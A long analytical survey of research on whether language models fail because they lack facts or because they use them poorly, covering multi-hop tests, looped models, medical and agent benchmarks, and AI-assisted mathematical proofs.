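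Yang and colleagues tested how well 41 models combine facts. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family when answering without written reasoning, but clearly better when they wrote out their steps. In 2024, a developer who wanted an assistant to answer questions that require combining two facts would have gained more from letting it write out its steps than from making it larger.

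Most assistants now think before answering hard questions, so two-hop failures matter less in practice than the low scores suggest. But written steps help most when the steps are clear from the question. If a question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born, the model can see that it needs to find the year and then the winner. But a model reading an article on Raynaud's syndrome gets no cue to recall what fish oil does to blood. It has to come up with that step before it can write it down, and this may require the kind of unprompted combination that models do badly without thinking.

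This may partly answer Patel's question about missing discoveries, but that is only a conjecture, because two-hop tests always state the chain to follow. A model might also find such connections by writing down many loosely related facts and comparing them, as Gwern proposes, without combining them in a single pass.

### Looped models

If a model fails because it finds the middle answer too late, one remedy is a looped model, which sends its internal state through the same layers again. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. It does as much computation as a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers. On the second run, the model can use a middle answer it found in its later layers to look up a fact stored in its earlier ones.

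Looping may also correct the mismatch between internal forms. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their eight-layer model the same weights as the bottom four, so the upper layers had to handle words and internal states in much the same way. Without looping, the model was near chance on questions whose second fact it had never practised combining. With looping, it got 97% of these questions right if it had practised combining the first fact, and 84% if it had practised combining neither. On real facts from Wikidata, a public database, the same design scored 79% and 66%. These models were tiny, and a different architecture scored only 54% on the hardest set of invented facts.

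OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first leading model said to use looping. Fortune (2026) reported before the launch that part of Astra's network was looped, and that this worried safety experts because it could hide more of the model's reasoning. Latent Space called the model "lightly looped". Raschka points out that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

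Whatever the reason, Astra is much better at latent reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani wrote 24 prompts that require chaining facts together and ran each at least 20 times on both models with thinking turned off. One group of questions starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions identify the city in different ways, and each row of the table adds a lookup to the one above.

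| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and the prompts in the table are among those that Subramani found most instructive. But Astra didn't do worse than Sol on any of the 24. Astra is also unlikely to have seen the answers in training, because Subramani made up many of the questions.

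Astra also scored 100% on 1,000 lookup questions with up to ten hops, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. That result may be weaker evidence about stored knowledge, because if the facts were in the prompt, as they were in the tables for Opus 4.5, Astra didn't need to recall them from its weights. Filler still helped Astra on other tasks. With 500 filler tokens, its score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%, so extra computation could still improve its performance.

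Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the improvement, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. Looping could plausibly produce an improvement of this size, since doubling the depth would turn two or three hops into four to six if each hop takes a similar number of layers. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how Sol's depth compares with Astra's. Raschka thinks that Astra's performance comes mainly from better training methods and data, and that looping helps only a bit. Gemini 3 Pro also has a large lead over GPT-4 in latent reasoning, though no one has reported looping in either model.

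Raschka describes experiments that give more direct evidence on whether storage and use can be separated. With the number of parameters held fixed, looping barely changed how much models could memorise but made them better at multi-step mathematics problems. At least for small models, this counts against the objection that training may never improve use without changing storage.

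## Do models reason well when knowledge is not the obstacle?

Models often make mistakes even when they have every fact they need. In most tests that show this, they could draw the right conclusion if they used the right fact, but they don't use it. But some apparent reasoning failures come from unclear questions or from methods that nobody wrote down. On puzzles that need hardly any knowledge, the best new model does about as well as people.

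### Facts that the model already knows

Doctors avoid giving the diabetes drug metformin to patients with severe kidney disease because it can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) uses rules like this to test models' medical knowledge separately from their use of it. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 milligrams of metformin twice a day. When the researchers stated the danger and asked whether it was real, models agreed that it was. The researchers also asked whether the case supports the claim that the treatment will control her blood sugar, reduce her risk of heart disease and protect her kidneys. The expected answer is that the case contradicts the claim, but one response called the two unrelated on the grounds that metformin isn't known for protecting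 the kidneys, and didn't mention the danger.

The study tested six models on four types of task, with ten cases of each. The models were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered every case ten times, both with and without a prompt to think step by step. The table averages the published results over models and prompts.

| What the model has to judge | Knowledge check | Task itself |
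|---|---|---|
| Whether a result shows that a drug works | 93% | 46% |
| Whether drug, dose, schedule and patient fit together | 96% | 5% |
| Whether the evidence supports a clinician's diagnosis | 93% | 24% |
| Which risk is greatest, or whether a case is urgent | 86% | 9% |

Jullien and colleagues report that models averaged 92% on the knowledge checks and 25% on the tasks, although their results for individual models average about 21% on the tasks. They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it reliably.

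Bad reasoning alone can't explain scores this low. Each task has three possible answers (the claim follows from the case, contradicts it, or does neither), so random guessing would score about 33%. The models scored well below that and gave the same answer to the same case 87% of the time, so they were consistently choosing answers the researchers had marked as wrong. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the weakest medical knowledge and the least consistent answers, yet it scored highest on the risk questions. OpenAI's o3 got none of them right.

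Shortcuts explain some of this. Several responses treated the most frequent side effect as the most serious risk, for example, ranking pain at the injection site above heart attacks. But the marking is also questionable. In one case, 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a cream, and the claim is that the cream speeds up healing. Without a comparison group, the result doesn't show whether the cream works. By the study's definition, a case and a claim contradict each other only if they can't both be true, so the right answer should be "neither". Jullien and colleagues praise a response that gives this answer, but their template for such questions marks "contradiction" as correct, so a model could lose many points by reasoning well.

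The metformin response is a failure under any marking scheme, because it overlooked a danger to the patient. But the knowledge check only required the model to agree with a full statement of that danger. As with the car wash, the model could confirm the fact but didn't see that it was relevant. The study is therefore better evidence that models overlook relevant facts than that they can't reason with them. It also predates models released since August 2025, so it can't show how often current models make such mistakes.

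#### Comparing two numbers

Questions with a definite answer avoid the marking problem. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters which of two rivers is longer, which of two cities has more people, and similar questions about eight other quantities. They also asked the models for each number separately. Every model's direct comparisons were less accurate than comparisons based on the numbers it gave.

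The wrong choices followed superficial cues. Models tended to favour the name in a particular position in the question, the more famous name, or the name that occurs more often near words like "longest". Position had the largest effect, and the smallest Qwen3 model tested was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position the model preferred. For the smallest models, a simple formula based only on these cues predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did.

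Larger models relied more on their own numbers when making comparisons, especially when the numbers were far apart or close to the truth. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave more accurate numbers than some much larger ones but made worse comparisons. The larger models did better here because they used their knowledge better, whereas on the obscure facts that Li and Artificial Analysis tested, size seemed to matter because it let models store more.

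Thinking raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not make their choices fully consistent with their numbers. In some cases a model picked an answer first and then produced numbers to justify it. In others it ran out of tokens, because Lehmann and colleagues allowed only 1,024 for thinking and the answer.

The researchers were slightly generous in measuring what the models knew, because they counted the number closest to the truth when a reply contained several. Most of the test also required an immediate answer, so it resembles the two-hop questions on which models do badly without thinking. Leading models would probably do much better, since even among the models tested, the larger ones used their numbers more often.

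### Facts supplied in the prompt

Giving a model the facts it lacks shows whether its errors came from not having them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, ran this test with 1,500 questions that need several steps. A third ask about chains of recent facts from Wikidata, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. The rest are programming and mathematics problems. They broke each question into the facts or steps it needs, about four or five on average, and asked the model about each one ten times. They then asked the full question again with the missing facts added to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers before and after.

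| Model | Wikidata chains | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 → 94 | 48 → 49 | 94 → 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 → 92 | 40 → 41 | 85 → 87 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 → 91 | 24 → 26 | 59 → 58 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 33 → 34 | 29 → 27 | 40 → 40 |

On the Wikidata questions, most of the models' errors came from missing knowledge. Many of the facts dated from after their training, and once GPT-4.1 mini and the Qwen3 models were given them, they could follow the chain. This fits the view that models mainly lack knowledge. The programming results favour the view that models mainly struggle to use it. The models already knew more of the facts about how to call particular functions, and supplying the rest hardly helped.

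A program can fail even if it uses every function correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, used all the required facts in 77% of the programming problems. It used them all and produced a working program in only 41% of the problems, so nearly half of its attempts with the right facts still failed. The cause may have been faulty inference or an unfamiliar method, but these results can't distinguish the two.

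Llama 3.2 11B barely improved, even on the Wikidata questions, while a Qwen3 model less than a sixth of its size made very large gains. The ability to use facts in a prompt evidently depends on training as well as size. Feng and colleagues also warn that supplying correct facts can make results worse, but when the facts are simply added to the prompt, most of the declines are within the margin of error, including Llama's on programming.

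Supplying only the missing facts also reveals which ones matter, so the researchers ran a harder version that supplied the missing facts for all 500 questions in a group at once. On the Wikidata questions, the share that Qwen3 1.7B answered correctly while using every required fact fell from 84% to 22%, while GPT-4.1 mini's share stayed at 71%. The stronger model could pick out what it needed from a long list, at least when the question indicated what to look for.

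### Facts spread over thousands of files

At work, the relevant facts rarely come in a list. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a test of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The test has four projects, each running over several weeks, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The agents receive thousands of files and have to complete 91 tasks in all, producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Graders check each piece of work against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis also has outputs compared in pairs for the quality of their analysis and presentation.

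The files include emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model got above 50%.

The 3% figure makes the models look worse than they were, because a model fails a task if it misses a single detail. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 85% of the time would meet all 20 only about 4% of the time. A skilled professional might not meet every criterion either. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra.

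The types of errors are more informative than the overall score. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but, as The Decoder reports, overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources. Those details were in the files, so storing more facts would not have helped a model find them. An agent has to consider that a remark in one meeting might change the meaning of a number in a spreadsheet, and the task may give no hint of this. GPT-4.1 mini's task with its list of facts was easier because each question named the links in the chain.

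An agent may fail a criterion because it lacks the profession's unwritten knowledge, not because it used the files poorly. An experienced product manager, for example, knows what a good memo contains and which risks a board will ask about, and the files may not explain this. The published scores don't separate these causes.

### A correction that the agents read but did not use

An astronomy study makes the separation easier because it traces particular errors to their sources. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce published results from the papers and public data. One 2022 paper measures how far a group of stars with few heavy elements extends around the centre of the Milky Way. The agents found the same concentration of stars but could not reproduce its reported size of about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or nearly 9,000 light years.

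Part of the trouble was a small correction to satellite measurements of parallax, the tiny shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. Astronomers use parallax to calculate the distance of such stars. The paper gives a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds, and a star near the centre of the galaxy has a parallax of only about 0.12 milliarcseconds, so the correction changes its calculated distance by roughly 15%. The agents read the correction and carried out the later calculation, but didn't see that the calculation needed it.

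The researchers then tested how much such choices matter by combining three ways of selecting the stars with two ways of treating the region near the galactic plane, and running each combination with and without the correction. The twelve analyses gave sizes from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one, which included the correction, gave about 2.7. The agents connected the correction with the result only after these runs had shown its effect, and they had help, because the correction was already on the list of things to vary.

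This looks like a failure to use knowledge. The number was in the text, and any leading model surely knows the definition of parallax and the distance to the centre of the galaxy, which are enough to work out why the number matters. Wang and colleagues suggest that an experienced astronomer might make the connection by intuition. That intuition may be learned, but here a model could have made the connection with a line of arithmetic instead.

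The match at 2.7 is weak evidence that the agents had found the original method. The twelve results are spaced about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart on average, so one could easily have landed near the published figure by chance. Wang and colleagues make a similar point, and they fixed all twelve analyses in advance instead of adjusting them to match it.

#### Methods that the papers left out

Better reasoning would not have solved another problem the agents had with the same paper. When they followed its stated rules for selecting stars, they got nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The authors may have applied rules they didn't mention, or used a different version of the data. An astronomer might guess the missing rule from experience or write to the authors. An agent with only the paper and the public data can try several plausible rules, but it can't tell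 from the text which one is right.

Such gaps seem to be common. Wang and colleagues had agents examine 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left open at least one choice needed to reproduce the results. Some omitted the settings of the software that fitted a model to the data, and others omitted the researchers' assumptions before fitting. A human expert reviewed the findings, but a few may reflect damaged copies of the text. One concerns a simulation with "1,0243" particles, almost certainly 1,024³ with the superscript lost.

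If an agent fails to reproduce a result because the paper omits a step, it lacks knowledge, and the failure should not count against its reasoning. If it ignores a correction printed in the paper, it has failed to use knowledge. Tests that report only whether the final number matches would record the same failure in both cases. The study can't show how common each kind of failure is in current models, because it analyses only one paper in depth and doesn't name the models it used.

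### Puzzles that need little knowledge

If models struggle mainly because they overlook relevant facts, they should do better on tasks with few facts to overlook. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to testing this. It places an agent in simple, unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent must experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

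GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said in a statement published with the results that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He called this a step change in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently the model learns to do so. Astra presumably came close to the baseline on the remaining levels, since its overall score was nearly perfect.

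The comparison with older models may not be quite fair. OpenAI ran Astra with its own software, which changes two settings to match real use more closely, and reports its best score across effort levels. OpenAI says the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. It mentions no such changes for Sol, so they could account for part of the gap, though the gap is very large.

Earlier versions of the benchmark give the model a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The older models could already do this when someone had chosen the examples for them. On ARC-AGI-2, Sol scored 92.5% and Opus 5 scored 90.4%, close to Astra's 95%. They did badly when they had to decide for themselves what to try, which is where Astra made its big advance. The agents in the astronomy study had a similar weakness. They could run any analysis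 on the list but hadn't seen that the correction was worth investigating.

Astra's result is strong evidence that poor inference no longer limits the best models in small, unfamiliar worlds, but it doesn't show that they use a large store of knowledge equally well. In a simple game, almost everything on the screen might matter, and the agent finds out within seconds whether an idea works. A model reading a patient's notes has to recall the one relevant rule from everything it knows about medicine, and nothing in the notes indicates that it has forgotten something. Astra completed only 40.9% of OpenAI's internal data science tasks.

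The games also require some knowledge. People come to them with ideas about objects, obstacles and goals, and models can learn these ideas from training, as well as methods of exploring. OpenAI doesn't say how much practice Astra had with similar games. If it had a lot, the improvement would come partly from learned procedures, as those who doubt the distinction between storage and use would point out.

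### Attempts to measure knowledge and reasoning separately

Some researchers have tried to settle that doubt by measurement. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared fast and slow answers from 15 open models. For a fast answer, the model responded immediately. For a slow one, it gave a first answer and then revised it by thinking step by step. The researchers took fast accuracy as the measure of knowledge and the gain from thinking as the measure of reasoning:

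knowledge = A(fast)

reasoning = A(slow) − A(fast)

The gain from thinking is the share of questions on which it corrects a wrong answer, minus the share on which it makes a right answer wrong. On a broad set of exam questions, the average gain was 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It was slightly negative in law and history, and −3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues explain that thinking can't make up for missing facts and may introduce mistakes.

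Larger models improved mainly in their accuracy without thinking. From the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to the one with 32 billion, this accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from thinking rose by 5.4 points. Larger models were also much less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one after thinking. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters did so for 53% of its correct first answers, and the one with 70 billion for only 7%. The share of wrong answers that thinking corrected rose only from 29% to 38%.

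These measurements are useful for showing when thinking helps, but the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" don't fit them well. Thinking helps models recall single facts, as the experiments with related facts and filler tokens showed, and this method would count that extra recall as reasoning. It would also count latent reasoning as knowledge. Astra's lead over Sol on chained questions without thinking would therefore count as greater knowledge, even if both models had stored the same facts.

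The division also changes with training. In law, thinking lowered the accuracy of Qwen 32B by 2.3 points but raised that of QwQ 32B, a model of the same size that its developers trained to think, by 10.5. In philosophy, thinking raised accuracy by 3.8 points for Qwen 32B and 19.7 for QwQ 32B. The two models have almost the same fast accuracy, so such a large difference suggests that the method doesn't measure how much reasoning a subject requires or isolate a fixed part of what a model can do.

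#### Internal activity

Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied the astronomy papers) looked inside models for the distinction between knowledge and reasoning. They sorted 24 benchmarks into 8 that mainly require knowledge and 16 that mainly require reasoning, then gave all the questions to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured how widely the model spread its attention over the question and how many values in its internal state were close to zero.

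The benchmarks produced different patterns, but much of the difference in the lower layers came from how the questions ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. With or without it, they found no statistically significant difference between the knowledge and reasoning groups in the lower layers' near-zero values.

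A test on four multiple-choice benchmarks found a clearer contrast between knowledge and reasoning. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from three models' internal states before the models wrote anything. The classifiers worked better on the two knowledge benchmarks than on the two reasoning benchmarks, even when the researchers swapped the prompts between the groups. But the gap varied by benchmark. For the Qwen model, the classifier beat a simple baseline by 69 points on science questions, 22 on biomedical questions and 18 on logic questions. The biomedical benchmark, though classed as knowledge, was therefore much closer to the logic benchmark than to the science one.

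Even a consistent contrast between factual recall and mathematics would not require two separate faculties, because the same machinery could produce it. A model can often recall a fact in one pass, so the answer is available before it starts to write. A mathematics problem may need several written steps, and there may be no answer to detect until the model has produced them. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim.

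They also scored 16 models on all the benchmarks. Prompting them to think step by step raised the average reasoning score in 14 models and the knowledge score in 9. The typical change was 3.6 points for reasoning and almost nothing for knowledge. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, knowledge scores rose more reliably with model size.

Another of their tests shows why such scores are hard to interpret. On a mathematics and a science benchmark, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", making that the right answer. Accuracy typically fell by about 35 points, compared with only about 1 point when they added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option. A model that had recalled or worked out the original answer should have picked "none of the above" once that answer was removed. Models may instead have got many of the original questions right by choosing the most plausible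 option, so a high score can overstate both knowledge and reasoning.

To show that knowledge and reasoning depend on different parts of a model, researchers would need one change to the model that damages recall but leaves inference intact, and another that does the reverse. Yang and colleagues compared answers and Wang and colleagues measured internal activity, but neither group made such changes. The experiments with looped models come closer, because looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed memorisation.

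## What people contributed to AI's results in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had wanted for decades, with human help that ranged from telling a model to keep going to planning its approach. In the best-documented case, the person supplied almost no mathematics that the proof used. This suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed but had not been combining it. The importance of the human help is less clear, because nobody seems to have repeated any of these projects without it.

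### Two thirds of the zeros

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, which can be drawn as points on a plane. The points where it equals zero determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line. While the conjecture was still open, mathematicians proved that at least a certain share of the zeros lie on that line, and they raised this share from one third in 1974 to five twelfths, or just over 41.6%, in 2020.

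In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that each work from written instructions. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

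The result did not bring a proof of the hypothesis any closer. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that he saw no path from these methods to a full proof (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). Even a share of 100% would still allow rare exceptions.

The proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, that Claude could compute from either the primes or the zeros. It has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and the first version of the argument counted the positive ones. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also contributes at most one. The calculation from the primes shows that there are at least three positive eigenvalues for every four zeros.

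With 100 zeros, at least 75 eigenvalues are positive. If only 40 zeros were on the line, the other 60 would form 30 pairs, and at most 70 eigenvalues could be positive. With 50 on the line and 25 pairs off it, the maximum is exactly 75, so at least half the zeros must be on the line. Claude then found a sharper inequality about matrices that raised this lower bound to two thirds, and a better choice of test functions raised it to 67.2%.

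Most of the mathematics in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), which names Claude as its author, was already in print. The paper traces its calculation with primes to work that Montgomery published in 1973, which assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh later made explicit that the prime half of Montgomery's argument doesn't need that assumption, and Goldston and Suriajaya asked what would follow if the other half didn't need it either. Bombieri had shown in 2000 that the negative eigenvalues count the zeros off the critical line. A literature search by one of Claude's subagents found nobody who had combined the positive eigenvalues with Montgomery's calculation. Like Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, the conclusion followed from published work that nobody had put together.

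#### What the model had to look up

The session logs are the main reason to think that storage wasn't the obstacle. Claude uses these logs to reconstruct both steps of the proof in Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*. The main agent never went online. It recalled the theory that prompted the successful line of work, although hardly anything it had read during the session mentioned that theory. The subagent that proved the first half of the result had no internet access and named the closest published theorem from memory. Other subagents later downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was new.

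The first session had the same stored knowledge but made no useful progress. It left a list of 106 ideas that had passed its own tests, but none of them went into the proof. Claude reread the list and judged that each idea was a known theorem, a restatement of the hypothesis, a numerical check that proved nothing, or close to a tautology.

Claude also missed consequences of what it had proved. The draft showed that half of the zeros are both on the line and simple, meaning that the function vanishes only once there. After the draft had circulated, other copies of the model applied the new inequality differently and found that it already gave two thirds for these zeros as well, without any further facts.

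At both creative steps, the main agent gave a subagent a goal but steered it in the wrong direction, so good instructions weren't decisive. The main agent first asked for a bound on the number of negative eigenvalues. The subagent found no negative eigenvalues in any matrix it could compute, which made the bound useless, so it turned to the positive ones instead. For the second step, the main agent favoured a method other than the one that worked. The subagent's numerical experiments contradicted its instructions, and it then found the inequality, which has a five-line proof.

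#### What the encouragement did

Claude at first told Sumner that the lack of a proof was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". After he insisted that it needed to believe in itself, it agreed to start a broad search. Anthropic thinks that such messages helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, which it may have learned from text about how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, the encouragement offset an outdated picture of its own abilities that the model had stored. The paper credits encouragement with widening the search, but not with making any result more reliable.

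Besides encouraging Claude, Sumner offered three mathematical starting points, all of which failed. He asked which steps would bring a proof closer, and when Claude listed six, he told it to try them all at once. One of those attempts ran into an obstacle that later inspired the successful approach. Twenty-one hours into the session, with almost no progress made, he asked for more ideas. One of Claude's new ideas led to the proof for half the zeros, after which Sumner wrote "Push it to 2/3".

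Sumner's target of two thirds added less information than it seems to. Montgomery had already obtained that constant by assuming the hypothesis, and Claude had predicted the request three minutes before Sumner made it. The account describes Sumner's part as "thin in content and decisive in direction". This is the model's own judgment, since no person wrote or edited the account.

The encouragement coincided with a second attempt, a deeper search and much more computation, and no control run tested its effect separately. The first session ran roughly a thousand short-lived agents, while some subagents in the second worked for hours. The deeper search or luck could explain why only the second session succeeded. Anthropic used similar encouragement when Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, but a second success doesn't show what the model would have done without encouragement.

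A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers could run the same model many times with a fixed token budget, sending warm encouragement in half the runs and only "continue" at the same points in the others. If both groups did equally well, a short script could replace the person. If neither did better than a model given a larger budget from the start, even the script would be unnecessary.

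### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Three months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, which also covers a generalised version about a wider family of functions. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

The argument comes from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov needed to show that a certain set of points was not too large, so he built a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at every point, there are at most D/m points. Whether a root repeats depends on the polynomial's derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

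In the announcement, quoted by TheZvi, Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided the work to the right analogous situation. The ideas led Alpöge and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of these lifts could stand in for Stepanov's repeated roots. Claude then suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians. He says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

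It isn't clear who first thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge, but in his own words the toy setting "led us" there. The article also reports that he admitted in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them might make no sense. Sumner's session has a published log, but there is no similar one showing what Alpöge and Claude each contributed.

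Alpöge says he chose the problem and the approach. He had thought about the hypothesis since he was a student, and his choice probably conveyed far more expertise than "keep going" does. But some of that expertise may have come from another AI system. His timeline of the work starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced an AI proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That proof also drew on Stepanov.

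In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, Persiflage (2026) says that perhaps no other individual has been as adept as Alpöge at getting AI to prove new theorems. But Persiflage can't tell how much of this reflects Alpöge's skill and how much reflects access to better models and more computation. Comparing the August and November efforts doesn't help, because although an expert's direction may be why the November effort succeeded, that effort also lasted much longer and could build on the October result.

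#### The computer check

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The next day, two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed that it was correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check at the University of Waterloo, in which every file compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written program checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on and found no errors.

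Other people soon shortened the proof to about 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. The original was more than 200 times as long as it had to be. The check establishes that the theorem is true, but not which of the ideas were new or who had them. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, said in November that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

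### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Google DeepMind's result of December 2026 falls somewhere between the other two, but less is publicly known about the person's part. Radar Digital reported that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A computer checked the main theorems.

The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can factor in more than one way. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but if the system also includes the square root of −5, as Quanta Magazine's *Probability and Number Theory Collide — in a Moment* (2023) explains, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Each such system has a class group, a finite structure that measures how badly unique factoring fails. Individual class groups look irregular, but Cohen and Lenstra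 predicted how often each kind should appear.

*Cohen-Lenstra heuristics and vanishing of zeta functions for superelliptic curves* (2026) states the prediction for systems built from the square root of a negative number. For any odd prime ℓ, the share of systems in which the ℓ-part of the class group has the form A should be

∏ (1 − ℓ⁻ⁱ) / |Aut(A)|,

where the product runs over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and |Aut(A)| is the number of symmetries of A. When ℓ is 3, the formula predicts that about 56% of class groups have no 3-part at all and that 28% have one with three elements. There are two possible 3-parts with nine elements. One has 6 symmetries and should appear in 9.3% of cases, while the other has 48 and should appear in only 1.2%.

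Pagano is an expert in a related area of mathematics. He and Peter Koymans had proved a decades-old conjecture about how often the equation x² − dy² = −1 has whole-number solutions, using ideas from group theory, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Crack a Simple but Stubborn Class of Equations* (2022) describes. He could have told the agents which case was within reach, which method to adapt or which argument to abandon. It is unclear which of these he did, so this example doesn't establish how much the agents needed him.

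Two papers from DeepMind's earlier projects could both be described as joint work between people and AI, but the division of labour was very different. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, an agent called Aletheia supplied all the mathematics for one paper, using methods that the people on the project didn't know. For the other, it supplied the overall strategy and mathematicians worked out the details.

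### Old ideas and new ones

Many of the AI proofs appear to combine known ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". Roman Sauer recognised his own work in two of the hundreds of other results that OpenAI released the same day. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field. He wrote that OpenAI's model had used it on two problems that "could not be farther apart".

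Keating's first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it used "completely different ingredients", though that may only mean different from those in the quasi-Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory among its main tools, all of which mathematicians had developed earlier. The unfamiliar part seems to be how the proof uses them, especially in such enormously long chains. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

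The distinction between recombining ideas and having new ones may matter less than it seems. Claude's zeta paper describes its new ingredient as a different reading of a sum that others had published, which sounds like recombination. Maynard thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. Both descriptions can be true, because seeing that two existing ideas fit together can be a new idea. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas.

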